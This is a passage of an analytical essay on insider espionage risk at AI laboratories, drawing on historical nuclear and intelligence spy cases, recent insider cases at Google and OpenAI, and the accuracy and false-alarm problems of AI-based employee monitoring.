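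Pakistan also needed parts, and someone who had worked for a subcontractor would know which ones to order. The U.S. Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980) mentions 6,500 tubes of a special hard type that left the Netherlands in connection with the case. According to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison for asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, but an appeals court overturned the verdict on a technicality. Dutch ministers later reported signs that the technology had spread to Iran, Libya and North Korea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

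Khan was a highly trained engineer, so his case is better evidence about contractors than about people who lack expertise. His formal clearance mattered less than the fact that people at the plant knew him and needed a translator.

Mordechai Vanunu worked for nine years as a technician and operator at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear research center. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986), the Sunday Times article that published his information, describes the underground plant where he worked, which made components for nuclear weapons. Vanunu took 57 photographs inside the center before he left the country, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Vanunu Affair*.

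Vanunu had lost his job at the center in October 1985, apparently because the authorities suspected him of pro-Palestinian views. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices ‘Profound Shock’ at Vanunu Spy Conviction* reports that he still had his films and notes when he left Israel three months later. Israeli agents seized him before the article appeared, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

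Experts concluded from photographs taken by Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant, that Israel had the world's sixth-largest stockpile of nuclear weapons, according to the Associated Press (2000), though the photographs did not teach anyone how to build a bomb. A technician at an AI-run laboratory could help a rival make a similar estimate. If he told the rival how many chips were working and how often new ones arrived, it could judge how far behind it was and whether an expensive theft was worth attempting.

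Edward Snowden worked for contractors at the National Security Agency's site in Hawaii, for some of that time as a system administrator. His electronic access let him open files that had nothing to do with his duties. In 2012 and 2013 he copied a very large number of secret documents, which he gave to journalists. The public learned his name because he chose to reveal it, and investigators struggled to establish how much he had taken. A spy with the same access could have given the documents to a foreign intelligence service.

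Two months after the first articles appeared, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it planned to replace about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators with automated systems. An AI-run laboratory could replace an even larger share. But the few administrators it kept for emergencies might each control more of its systems, so losing one to a rival could do more damage.

Suppliers have their own reasons for wanting a customer's secrets. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of secrets about the 2-nanometer manufacturing process of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The prosecutors accused him of asking former colleagues for details that would help his new employer sell etching machines to TSMC. They requested prison terms of 7 to 14 years, and in December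 they also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary.

The three were engineers, not maintenance staff, and TSMC noticed the suspicious activity itself. But the alleged motive could arise wherever a supplier's staff work closely with a customer's. A company that sells cooling or network equipment would like to know what an AI laboratory plans to build next, even if it has no interest in AI research.

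### What support staff could supply

Support staff could give a rival four kinds of help, though some would be much less useful than others against digital, encrypted secrets.

| What the insider supplies | Earlier examples | Equivalent at an AI-run laboratory | Likely value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and drawings | Greenglass's sketches, Vanunu's photographs | Storage drives, discarded chips, papers, photographs of screens | Low if drives are encrypted and screens are in guarded rooms |
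| Physical access for others | None of these cases clearly involved it | Letting in a person or a device | High when the systems cannot be reached from outside |
| System privileges | Snowden's administrator account | Copying weights or files, or giving someone else permission to | Very high |
| Layout and routine | Koval's reports on sites and shipments, Greenglass's lists of people | Shifts, deliveries, numbers of chips, names of key staff | Moderate, mainly for planning another theft |

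Physical objects would lose the most value to a spy. Koski thought an expert could tell from a drawing of a lens mold what the lens was for. But nobody can tell from the outside of a server which training method it is running, and encryption would protect its drives. A repair technician at an AI-run laboratory would usually have less to steal than Greenglass did, even though the technician would work closer to the secrets.

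Physical access might become more valuable. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy observed that the atomic spies did their damage without anyone breaking into a site by force. Force was unnecessary because the spies could carry papers out or remember what they knew. But if a laboratory disconnects its computers from outside networks, hackers abroad may need somebody in the building. If the hackers supplied the expertise, that person could be a guard or an electrician who doesn't understand AI or even know what the theft is for.

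The best-known estimate of what such help would cost comes from Dean, who wrote in April 2025 that a relatively amateur attempt could probably steal important insights from a leading American AI company. One of his examples was bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. This is a guess, as he cites no case in which it happened and no test of whether it would work. It is plausible for an ordinary office, given how easily security testers found sensitive information in the 46 companies they visited, but the cleaner would still have to come across the right whiteboard or document. The sum is also within the $10,000 that RAND allows for an operation by a single professional hacker, so a company could be at risk even if no state were interested in it.

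An AI-run laboratory could make this kind of theft much harder. It would have fewer researchers and so fewer whiteboards, and it could confine the most sensitive discussions to rooms where cleaners worked only under escort. But if it also required key staff to live on the site, it would need cooks, drivers and plumbers close to them. These workers would know a lot about the key staff, even without being able to read the research.

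Knowledge about colleagues is easy to underrate. Any observant employee could have written Greenglass's list of possible recruits, which had nothing to do with explosives. If only 100 people at a laboratory had privileged access, a rival would first need to find out who they were and which of them had money troubles, a grievance or a failing marriage. A receptionist or a driver might know. Encryption would not protect what they knew, and they could pass it on without leaving a trace on the laboratory's computers.

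Support staff generally see little, but those with system privileges are the main exception, because an administrator can copy files without understanding them. Greenglass disappointed the Soviets when they asked for a formula because he could give them only what he had seen and understood. If he had run a file server that held the formula, he could have copied it without understanding the mathematics.

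### Why a rival might choose them, and why it might not

Support staff usually earn much less than researchers, so a given bribe means more to them. A cleaner paid $35,000 a year takes about seven weeks to earn $5,000, while a researcher paid $1 million takes less than two days. Yet money does not seem to have been the main motive in any of the six cases from Greenglass to Snowden, although the joint committee thought it might have influenced Greenglass. These cases are famous because of what the spies took, and people who sell small secrets for cash rarely become famous. Many of the servicemen who tried to sell secrets in the 1980s had low ranks, which suggests that pay matters more than the six cases indicate.

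Turnover gives a rival more people to approach and more chances to place its own agents. Suppose a data center has 500 support workers and replaces 30% of them each year. It would hire 150 people a year, so over five years 1,250 people would have worked there. A foreign intelligence service could tell several agents to apply to the laboratory's contractors and wait for one of them to get a job, instead of relying on the luck that brought Koval to Oak Ridge.

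Contractors may also check their staff less carefully than the laboratory checks its researchers. Koval received top-secret clearance although he had spent eight years in the Soviet Union, and Khan's employers let him into a plant for which he had no clearance. But checks on scientists failed too. The Manhattan Project accepted Britain's assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy without making its own inquiries.

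According to the joint committee, wartime security officers also had less time to screen the few people who knew most, because the project's existence was itself a secret and they had to keep every worker from talking, however little that worker knew. An AI laboratory's existence is not secret, so its investigators could concentrate on people with valuable access. They would have to include administrators and the staff who let visitors in, as well as senior researchers.

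The strongest reason to ignore most support staff is that they know little. The committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian atomic projects, and that only a few hundred of them could have given the Soviets extensive and vital information. It thought Soviet intelligence had largely passed over ordinary workers for this reason. But the committee was judging from the spies it knew about, who did not include Koval or Seborer. Soviet intelligence may have been more interested in technicians than it seemed in 1951.

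Large numbers could partly make up for the low value of each recruit. Suppose that a laboratory has 800 support workers and that each has a 0.05% chance of being compromised, a tenth of the rate that Dean assumes for people with privileged access. The chance that at least one is compromised is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^800 = 33%

Among 100 people with privileged access, at Dean's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one spy is 39%. So the laboratory would be almost as likely to have a spy among its support staff as among the people who know its secrets. A spy among the support staff would usually do far less harm, unless he was an administrator or was helping somebody else.

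Dean's figures for compromised employees leave out most support staff, including the cleaner in his example. When OpenBrain cuts its privileged staff from 2,000 to 100, the number of technicians, guards and cleaners need not fall, and it might rise as the company builds more data centers.

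## What insiders have taken from AI companies so far

The three best-known accusations against insiders at AI companies all concern engineers, not technicians or cleaners. Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages of Google's secrets, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. xAI sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in 2025. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, over a recording device in a conference room. Only Ding has been tried in a criminal court.

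### Linwei Ding and Google's data centers

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centers where the company trains its AI models. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Prosecutors said he tried to avoid detection by first copying the material into Apple Notes and turning the notes into PDFs, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*.

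Ding was already preparing to leave Google. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said Ding didn't tell Google about either company. They also alleged that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern scanned his badge at Google to make it seem he was in the office.

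Counts of what Linwei Ding took vary widely. The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files. The second, in 2025, mentioned more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Wire China reports that prosecutors alleged he stole 105 trade secrets and uploaded over 1,200 documents, totaling more than 14,000 pages. The evidence at trial concerned more than 2,000 pages. The larger totals probably include material prosecutors did not rely on at trial.

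Even 2,000 pages is nearly 300 times as much text as the 20 kilobytes Dean uses to define privileged access. But Ding's pages were mostly about hardware and the software that runs it. *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft Of Confidential*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, lists Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The list doesn't include any model weights.

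Google first noticed some of the uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at an investor conference in China, and the FBI obtained warrants to search his house and his cloud account.

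The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the seven espionage convictions for lack of such proof, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give the government the secrets. Timing also mattered because Ding applied for a Chinese government talent program, promising to help the country build computing infrastructure, in late 2023, months after he made the uploads.

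On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, with a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The law allows up to ten years for each count, but the judge said the standard range in this case was zero to six months and that it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. At the sentencing he called the theft systematic and brazen. Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, quotes the August ruling's description of it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Both descriptions could be fair, since Ding copied files for about a year but seems to have had no firm plan for using them.

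The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Some later news reports still say he stole for China, although the August ruling rejected that.

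It is also unclear whether any rival gained much. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, along with a Chinese startup program called MiraclePlus and three related firms. It accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft of trade secrets, which leaves open whether the company benefited. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform for training AI models and that MiraclePlus denies having invested in it. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying Google's technology, but there is no public sign that Zhisuan built one. Many of his files described chips that Google designs for its own data centers, and a startup without those chips would have had trouble using the files.

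### Engineers who change employers

Secrets can also leak from one American company to another. In its suit, xAI accused Li, who had worked on its chatbot Grok, of taking confidential information before starting a new job at OpenAI. Mint reports that OpenAI and Apple are in court over claims that employees took confidential files to their new jobs.

These are civil suits, which a company may bring partly to discourage other employees from leaving, so xAI's accusation is weaker evidence than Ding's conviction. An engineer can also help a new employer without taking any files, by remembering which methods worked. Much of this is legal, and it probably spreads more knowledge between American AI companies than theft does. An AI-run laboratory with few researchers would lose fewer of them to competitors, so automation might reduce such leaks even if it did little to stop spies.

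### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that the device was a programmable computer with a microphone and a detachable camera, of a type that sells for $24. OpenAI's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials.

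Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had joined OpenAI in July 2025, planted the recorder about two days before the security staff found it. He had no authority to enter the room. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the Justice Department's announcement, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device In OpenAI Executive Conference*, describe the main allegations:

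- Before 28 September, Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars, and about where its executives worked.
- Between 24 and 30 September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a "continuous audio recorder" and encrypt a memory card. Some of the questions concerned this particular device.
- Security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates. On 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television.
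- The same day, security staff opened a bag that he had left in another room and found his wallet, his ID and a second, similar recorder.

A court filing points to a possible Saudi connection. According to a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in November, the filing says Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. He also asked which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Reuters also reported that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company there.

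Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, which his lawyer, William Pernik, emphasizes. Pernik calls the allegations "wholly out of character" and has asked people not to draw conclusions from his client's nationality. Alfozan, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. Pernik says the flight was booked in advance and his client would not flee.

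OpenAI fired the employee involved. It says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data, and it recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. The device may have captured nothing. It could instead have sent recordings over Wi-Fi, because one of the alleged chatbot questions was about adding Wi-Fi, but no transmission has come to light.

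If the allegations are true, hiding a recorder would work better against an AI-run laboratory than Ding's method would. AI systems could take over the programming that gave Ding his access, but executives would still meet to discuss what the research had achieved and where to spend money next. Someone who hides a recorder doesn't have to understand what they say. OpenAI let only certain people use the room, but someone still got a recorder into it.

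### What OpenAI's employees could see

Even before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some of its staff were warning that secrets were too easy to reach, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Employees raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared collection, known as a monorepo. Anyone with access could read technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, its messaging service, and on GitHub, a site for storing code. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have protected it by making it hard for a thief to find anything useful, but AI agents can now search that much material.

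OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate collections with strict access controls. It said the monorepo contains no model weights or critical details of its models. Three of the people also said the company had not regularly checked its internal tools for security problems, and OpenAI says it now does. In August 2026, according to one person, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

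The critics are anonymous, and some may have left OpenAI on bad terms. Two break-ins support part of what they say. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, any employee could have read those details too. In July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security company, used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through them reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. Broad staff access therefore helps hackers too, because they need only one employee's account to see what thousands of people can see.

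OpenAI may not be unusual. In late October another security startup, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records.

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so intense. Aschenbrenner made much the same point in 2024. A year earlier, he had raised the danger inside OpenAI in a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

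OpenAI warns its staff about spies. According to Mint, its training includes a scenario in which a friendly parent at a playground turns out to be a spy. It also tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised.

### How the cases compare

Ding's case and Alfozan's are the best documented, though most of the second column below is still allegation.

| | Ding at Google | Alfozan at OpenAI |
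|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; espionage convictions overturned; both sides are appealing | Charged over the recorder; his lawyer disputes the picture |
| Access used | Files that he could open as an employee | A room that he had no authority to enter |
| Other people | An intern scanned his badge; the judge saw no link to the Chinese government | Contact with a Saudi royal; no named accomplice |
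| Time before discovery | About 19 months from the first upload | About two days |
| How the company found out | It noticed uploads | Staff found the device |
| Known gain for a rival | None proved | None |

Google could have caught Ding sooner, because his uploads left electronic traces from the first day. The recorder behind the television at OpenAI was much harder to notice. OpenAI says that after the recorder was found, it used its own AI to identify a suspect. Some of the main evidence against him came from questions he allegedly asked AI tools on his employer's systems and through his wife's account, both of which a more careful spy would have avoided.

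Ding was also careless. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defense official, told The Wire China that Ding had advertised Google's software in China more blatantly than people in similar cases. Someone who took the same files but told nobody and stayed at Google might not have been caught.

### Spies nobody has caught

Jacob Coxon worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he left in September 2026. He said on a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He has seen how both companies hire and thinks they do very little vetting. But he has published no evidence of a spy, so his figure is an opinion. Randy Watt, a security consultant, was also giving an opinion when he told Mint that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there."

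Coxon's figure can at least be compared with the rates of spying in earlier cases. For a 90% chance that at least one of Anthropic's 5,300 employees was a spy, each would need a chance of about:

ln 10 / 5,300 = 0.043%, or one in 2,300

That is about a quarter of the rate of known spies at Los Alamos and less than a tenth of Dean's 0.5%. Coxon's estimate for a company of this size is cautious by those standards. But the chance would be only about 3% at the rate for Americans with security clearances, which is very roughly one in 200,000. The few cases at AI companies do not show which rate is closer, because nobody knows what share of spies the companies catch.

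Governments do recruit insiders in Silicon Valley. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about Twitter users who criticized the kingdom. Twitter was not an AI company, and the data would not have helped anyone build a model, but a government that paid that much for it might pay far more for a leading AI laboratory's research.

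A state-trained spy might also take longer to find. Fuchs went undetected for about five years after he reached Los Alamos. The release of ChatGPT made AI companies much more attractive to spies, and Alfozan was arrested less than four years later. An agent who joined one of these companies in 2023 and was as careful as Fuchs could easily still be spying there.

These companies are also far from being AI-run laboratories. Google had well over 100,000 employees when Ding began copying files, too many for its investigators to watch each one closely. In a laboratory with 100 people to watch, somebody might have questioned his repeated PDF uploads much sooner.

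## Using AI to watch a laboratory's own employees

In Dean's forecast, the final step to a laboratory without spies depends mostly on AI surveillance of the people who are left. For years, companies have used software to look for disloyal employees, and language models now let that software analyze what people write as well as count what they do. But spies are so rare that even an accurate system mostly flags innocent people. With a small staff, investigators would have time to check every alert, though the software would be no more accurate.

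### How the monitoring works

Most systems start with a statistical baseline of each employee's normal activity. The software records when people sign in, which files they open, what they print and where they send email. It scores each day's activity by how far it departs from the baseline and sends the highest scores to an analyst as alerts. An engineer who normally opens 20 files a day and then copies 2,000 in one night would get a high score. But her manager might have asked her to move an old project to a new server, so the analyst has to find out why she copied them.

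A baseline can also come from an employee's colleagues. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that compares the data each person exports with what others in similar jobs export, and flags only those who stand out. This would work less well in an AI-run laboratory, because if only three people choose the research directions, each has two colleagues for comparison.

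Companies also restrict how data can leave, for example by blocking uploads to personal accounts, disabling USB ports or stopping large email attachments. Some plant decoys, such as fake files that nobody has a reason to open.

Marked copies, which RAND includes in its measures for level 4, help trace a leak. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker by sending emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. With two choices at each gap, a message with seven gaps can have 2^7 = 128 versions, enough to give each of 100 people a different one.

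Continuous vetting covers life outside work. The US government used to wait five or ten years before reinvestigating people with security clearances. It now also automatically checks their criminal, financial and travel records in between, so a sudden debt or an arrest can prompt questions within days.

### What language models add

Older software can detect that an employee sent 40 messages to an outside address, but not whether they were about a job offer or a child's football team. A language model can read the messages, compare them with calendars, documents and sign-in records, and explain in plain words why something looks suspicious. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that AI agents with these abilities could make routine monitoring possible across whole organizations, whereas current systems produce far more false alarms than analysts can review.

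*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) describes a design that divides the work between two models. The first model reads ten events at a time, sometimes alongside similar events from the same person's past, and gives them 17 scores between 0 and 1 for things such as after-hours activity, use of USB drives and access to sensitive files. The second model reads only these scores, in order, and looks for runs of high ones, because a theft usually takes several steps that each look harmless.

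An AI system could read every event that monitoring software recorded for a small staff of 100 people, though no security team could. In one organization that researchers studied, such software recorded about 1,000 events per person on each active day. At that rate, 100 people would produce 100,000 events a day.

### Tests on simulated companies

Real companies seldom share their employees' records, so most researchers test detectors on data from the CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University. The data describes simulated companies with scripted insiders. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version r4.2 has 1,000 employees, 70 of them insiders, and 32.8 million activities, of which 7,316 are part of an attack. Version r5.2 has 2,000 employees and 99 insiders.

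Language models can get excellent scores on this data. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RedChronos*, tested a system developed at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. On r4.2 it caught 98.7% of malicious items and wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal ones, and 93% of its alerts were correct. But to get a balanced test, the researchers had cut the normal items to fewer than 20,000. Their figures imply that almost a quarter of the test items were malicious. In the full data, only about one activity in 4,500 is. If the system had the same error rates there, the share of correct alerts would be:

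(0.987 / 4,500) / (0.987 / 4,500 + 0.022) = about 1%

The choice of model also mattered. Given the same instructions, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 2.2% of normal items on r4.2, while Llama 3.3 flagged 64%. RedChronos is supposed to combine votes from several models, but its published results are identical to those of DeepSeek-V3 alone on r4.2 and to those of another DeepSeek model alone on r5.2. That other model wrongly flagged 16% of normal items on r4.2. A company that had to pick a model before knowing which items were normal might get much worse results than the published ones.

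Alghamdi and colleagues used 4,410 malicious and 5,161 normal stretches of activity from r5.2, and acknowledge that their precision figures do not reflect how rare attacks are. All of the normal activity came from the 99 insiders, before and after their attacks. The test therefore measures how well the system can tell an insider's malicious activity from their normal activity, but not how often it would flag a loyal employee.

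A detector can also react to who somebody is. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, trained a language model on ordinary workdays and scored each new day by how badly the model predicted it. The study measured success by AUC, the chance that a random day of wrongdoing scores higher than a random normal day, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Scoring the full record, which included job details and simulated personality traits, gave an AUC of 0.66. Scoring only what people did raised it to 0.84, while scoring only the personal details gave 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Including the personal details therefore made the score less accurate as well as less fair.

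In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) built a newer simulation with 51 days of Slack messages, phone calls and sign-in records, and planted three insiders in it. Ten language models looked for the two insiders who had acted deliberately, and all ten found both. In an earlier period when nothing had happened, eight of the models each wrongly flagged about one of 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 flagged 39.

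The hardest part was telling an insider from a victim. One insider, Jax, phoned a colleague, Chris, and 17 minutes later someone signed in to Chris's account from an unfamiliar computer at a home address. Every model connected the call to the sign-in, but eight of the ten still classed Chris as a suspect. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2 cleared him. They took into account that he had been working normally on his usual devices that day, so someone else was probably using his account. Such a false alarm could send investigators after the wrong person while the thief kept working. The newest models may well do better, but three insiders in one simulated company are too few to estimate any model's error rate reliably.

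### How far to trust synthetic data

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five security experts to rate the realism of 100 records from each of several datasets. CERT averaged 1.78 out of 5, mainly because the text of its emails and documents is nearly meaningless. Records from a competition between real students averaged 4.25. CERT is therefore a poor test of a model whose advantage is reading text, though it may be a fair test of software that counts events, because its daily patterns of activity looked normal.

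The same researchers used AI agents to simulate three 20-person organizations, with much more convincing messages. Four existing detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.96 on CERT and between 0.69 and 0.82 on the new data, on a scale where 1 means finding every attack with no false alarms. Detectors trained on CERT and tested on the new data typically flagged all the normal activity. A laboratory therefore could not assume that a system that did well on CERT would work on its own staff.

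Simulations written by AI may favor the model that wrote them. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) had Claude Sonnet 3.7 write computer logs in which 1% of messages indicated a threat. Claude then did better than GPT-4o at finding the threats. This may be because Claude is better at detection, or because it wrote the logs.

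### Tests on real employees

The most informative field test is about a decade old. In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues used 16 months of records from about 5,500 real computer users at an unnamed organization. A separate team secretly added 54 simulated cases of wrongdoing, based on real incidents, and the researchers had to find them without knowing what to look for. Their combined detector had an average AUC of 0.87 across the cases they analyzed individually.

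In a month with 150,000 days of individual activity, an AUC of 0.87 still means that about 19,500 normal days rank above a typical malicious one. An analyst needs only one good lead, though. In October 2012, the added cases included two groups of three conspirators, whose wrongdoing made up only about half a percent of their activity. The best detector ranked a day from one group 13th and a day from the other 17th out of the 150,000, so an analyst working down the list would have reached both groups quickly. But the researchers identified the best detector only afterwards, and other cases were harder to find.

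They could not measure the true rate of false alarms, because nobody knew whether any of the real employees were guilty of something.

Companies that use language models for this work have published little. Li and colleagues estimate from past records that RedChronos cuts the number of logs that Xiaohongshu's security staff must review by about 90%, but they don't report how many insiders it has caught. *ADR* (2026) gives results from a related system that watches AI agents at work inside a company. Of the alerts that reached human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless, such as authorized security tests, and 49% were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from complicated but legitimate work of the sort that researchers at an AI laboratory do every day, such as analyzing a large body of code.

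### What the polygraph showed

American security agencies have faced the same difficulty with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily signs while a person answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies, nearly all of them about specific incidents such as mock crimes. It concluded that the test could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance in such cases, at least among people with no training in beating it, but that it was almost certainly less accurate for screening employees.

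The committee then imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence justified. An examiner could set the test to be strict or lenient:

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The committee found neither choice acceptable. It advised agencies that still used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also thought the test might deter some spies and prompt others to confess, because people believe it works. The US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, later narrowed its screening program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

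### False alarms in a large staff and a small one

The base rate, meaning how common spies are before anyone looks, largely determines how many alerts are correct. Suppose that a system flags 80% of spies and 5% of innocent people. If r is the share of employees who are spies, then:

share of alerts that are correct = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.05 × (1 − r))

| Staff | Expected spies | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
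|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.8 on average | About 5 | 14% |
| 100 | 0.5 (Dean's rate of 0.5%) | 0.4 | About 5 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.1 (same rate as the 10,000) | 0.08 | About 5 | 1.6% |

The last row shows that with a smaller staff, 98% of alerts are still false if the proportion of spies stays the same. The share of correct alerts rises only if spies are more common among the people who remain, as they might be if a rival concentrated its recruiting on them.

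But if one thorough investigation takes two weeks, a single investigator would need 20 years to investigate 500 people and only ten weeks to investigate five. A laboratory of 100 people could even ignore the alerts and investigate everyone, which would give it a chance of finding the one spy in five whom the software misses. Four investigators could do this in a year, whereas a staff of 10,000 would require 400.

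These figures assume that the software judges each person once. A system that judges everyone every day has far more chances to be wrong. In a year of 250 working days, 100 people produce 25,000 days of activity. A 5% false-alarm rate would mean 1,250 false alarms a year, and even the 2.2% that RedChronos achieved on CERT would mean 550, or about two every working day. The daily rate would have to fall to 0.02% to produce only five a year. A small laboratory might manage two a day if most took only a few minutes to explain, but its analysts would probably start to dismiss alarms.

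False alarms also do harm. *HBEE* (2026), a simulation study, notes that in real life the behavior that triggers an alert may come from illness, family trouble, a change of job or neurodivergence. It recommends using alerts to decide whom a human investigator should look at first, and never to punish anyone automatically. The hybrid system that compares people in similar jobs adjusts each employee's threshold according to past alerts, whether or not they were correct, so one false alarm may make another about the same person more likely.

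How sensitive the system should be therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) analyzes this tradeoff for decoy files, which innocent employees sometimes open by accident. Requiring more evidence before an alarm protects the innocent but gives a spy more time. The best threshold depends on how the harm a spy could do in that extra time compares with the harm of a false accusation. Both would be great in an AI-run laboratory, because a spy could take months of research in a few days and a wrongly suspected research lead might be impossible to replace.

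### What monitoring misses

Monitoring software can only detect what leaves a record, so it would miss a research lead who repeated secrets from memory to someone in a park. Censors and guards watched Los Alamos closely and missed this sort of leak too. Vetting might find an unexplained payment or trip, but many spies since 1990 took no money.

Some of the most damaging American spies also knew the safeguards from the inside. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against Soviet intelligence, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. At least ten of the agents he betrayed were executed. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. He also paid $540,000 in cash for a house, far more than his salary could support. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the investigation moved slowly, and some officials believed his wife's family was rich. An automatic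 check of his finances would probably have flagged the spending years earlier, though someone would still have had to act on it.

Robert Hanssen, who worked in counterintelligence at the FBI, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. He searched the FBI's case files for signs that anyone suspected him. The computer recorded the searches, but nobody reviewed them in time. Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley. It identified Hanssen from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer. AI might have done better here as well, because it could have read every search in the log and flagged the ones for his own name.

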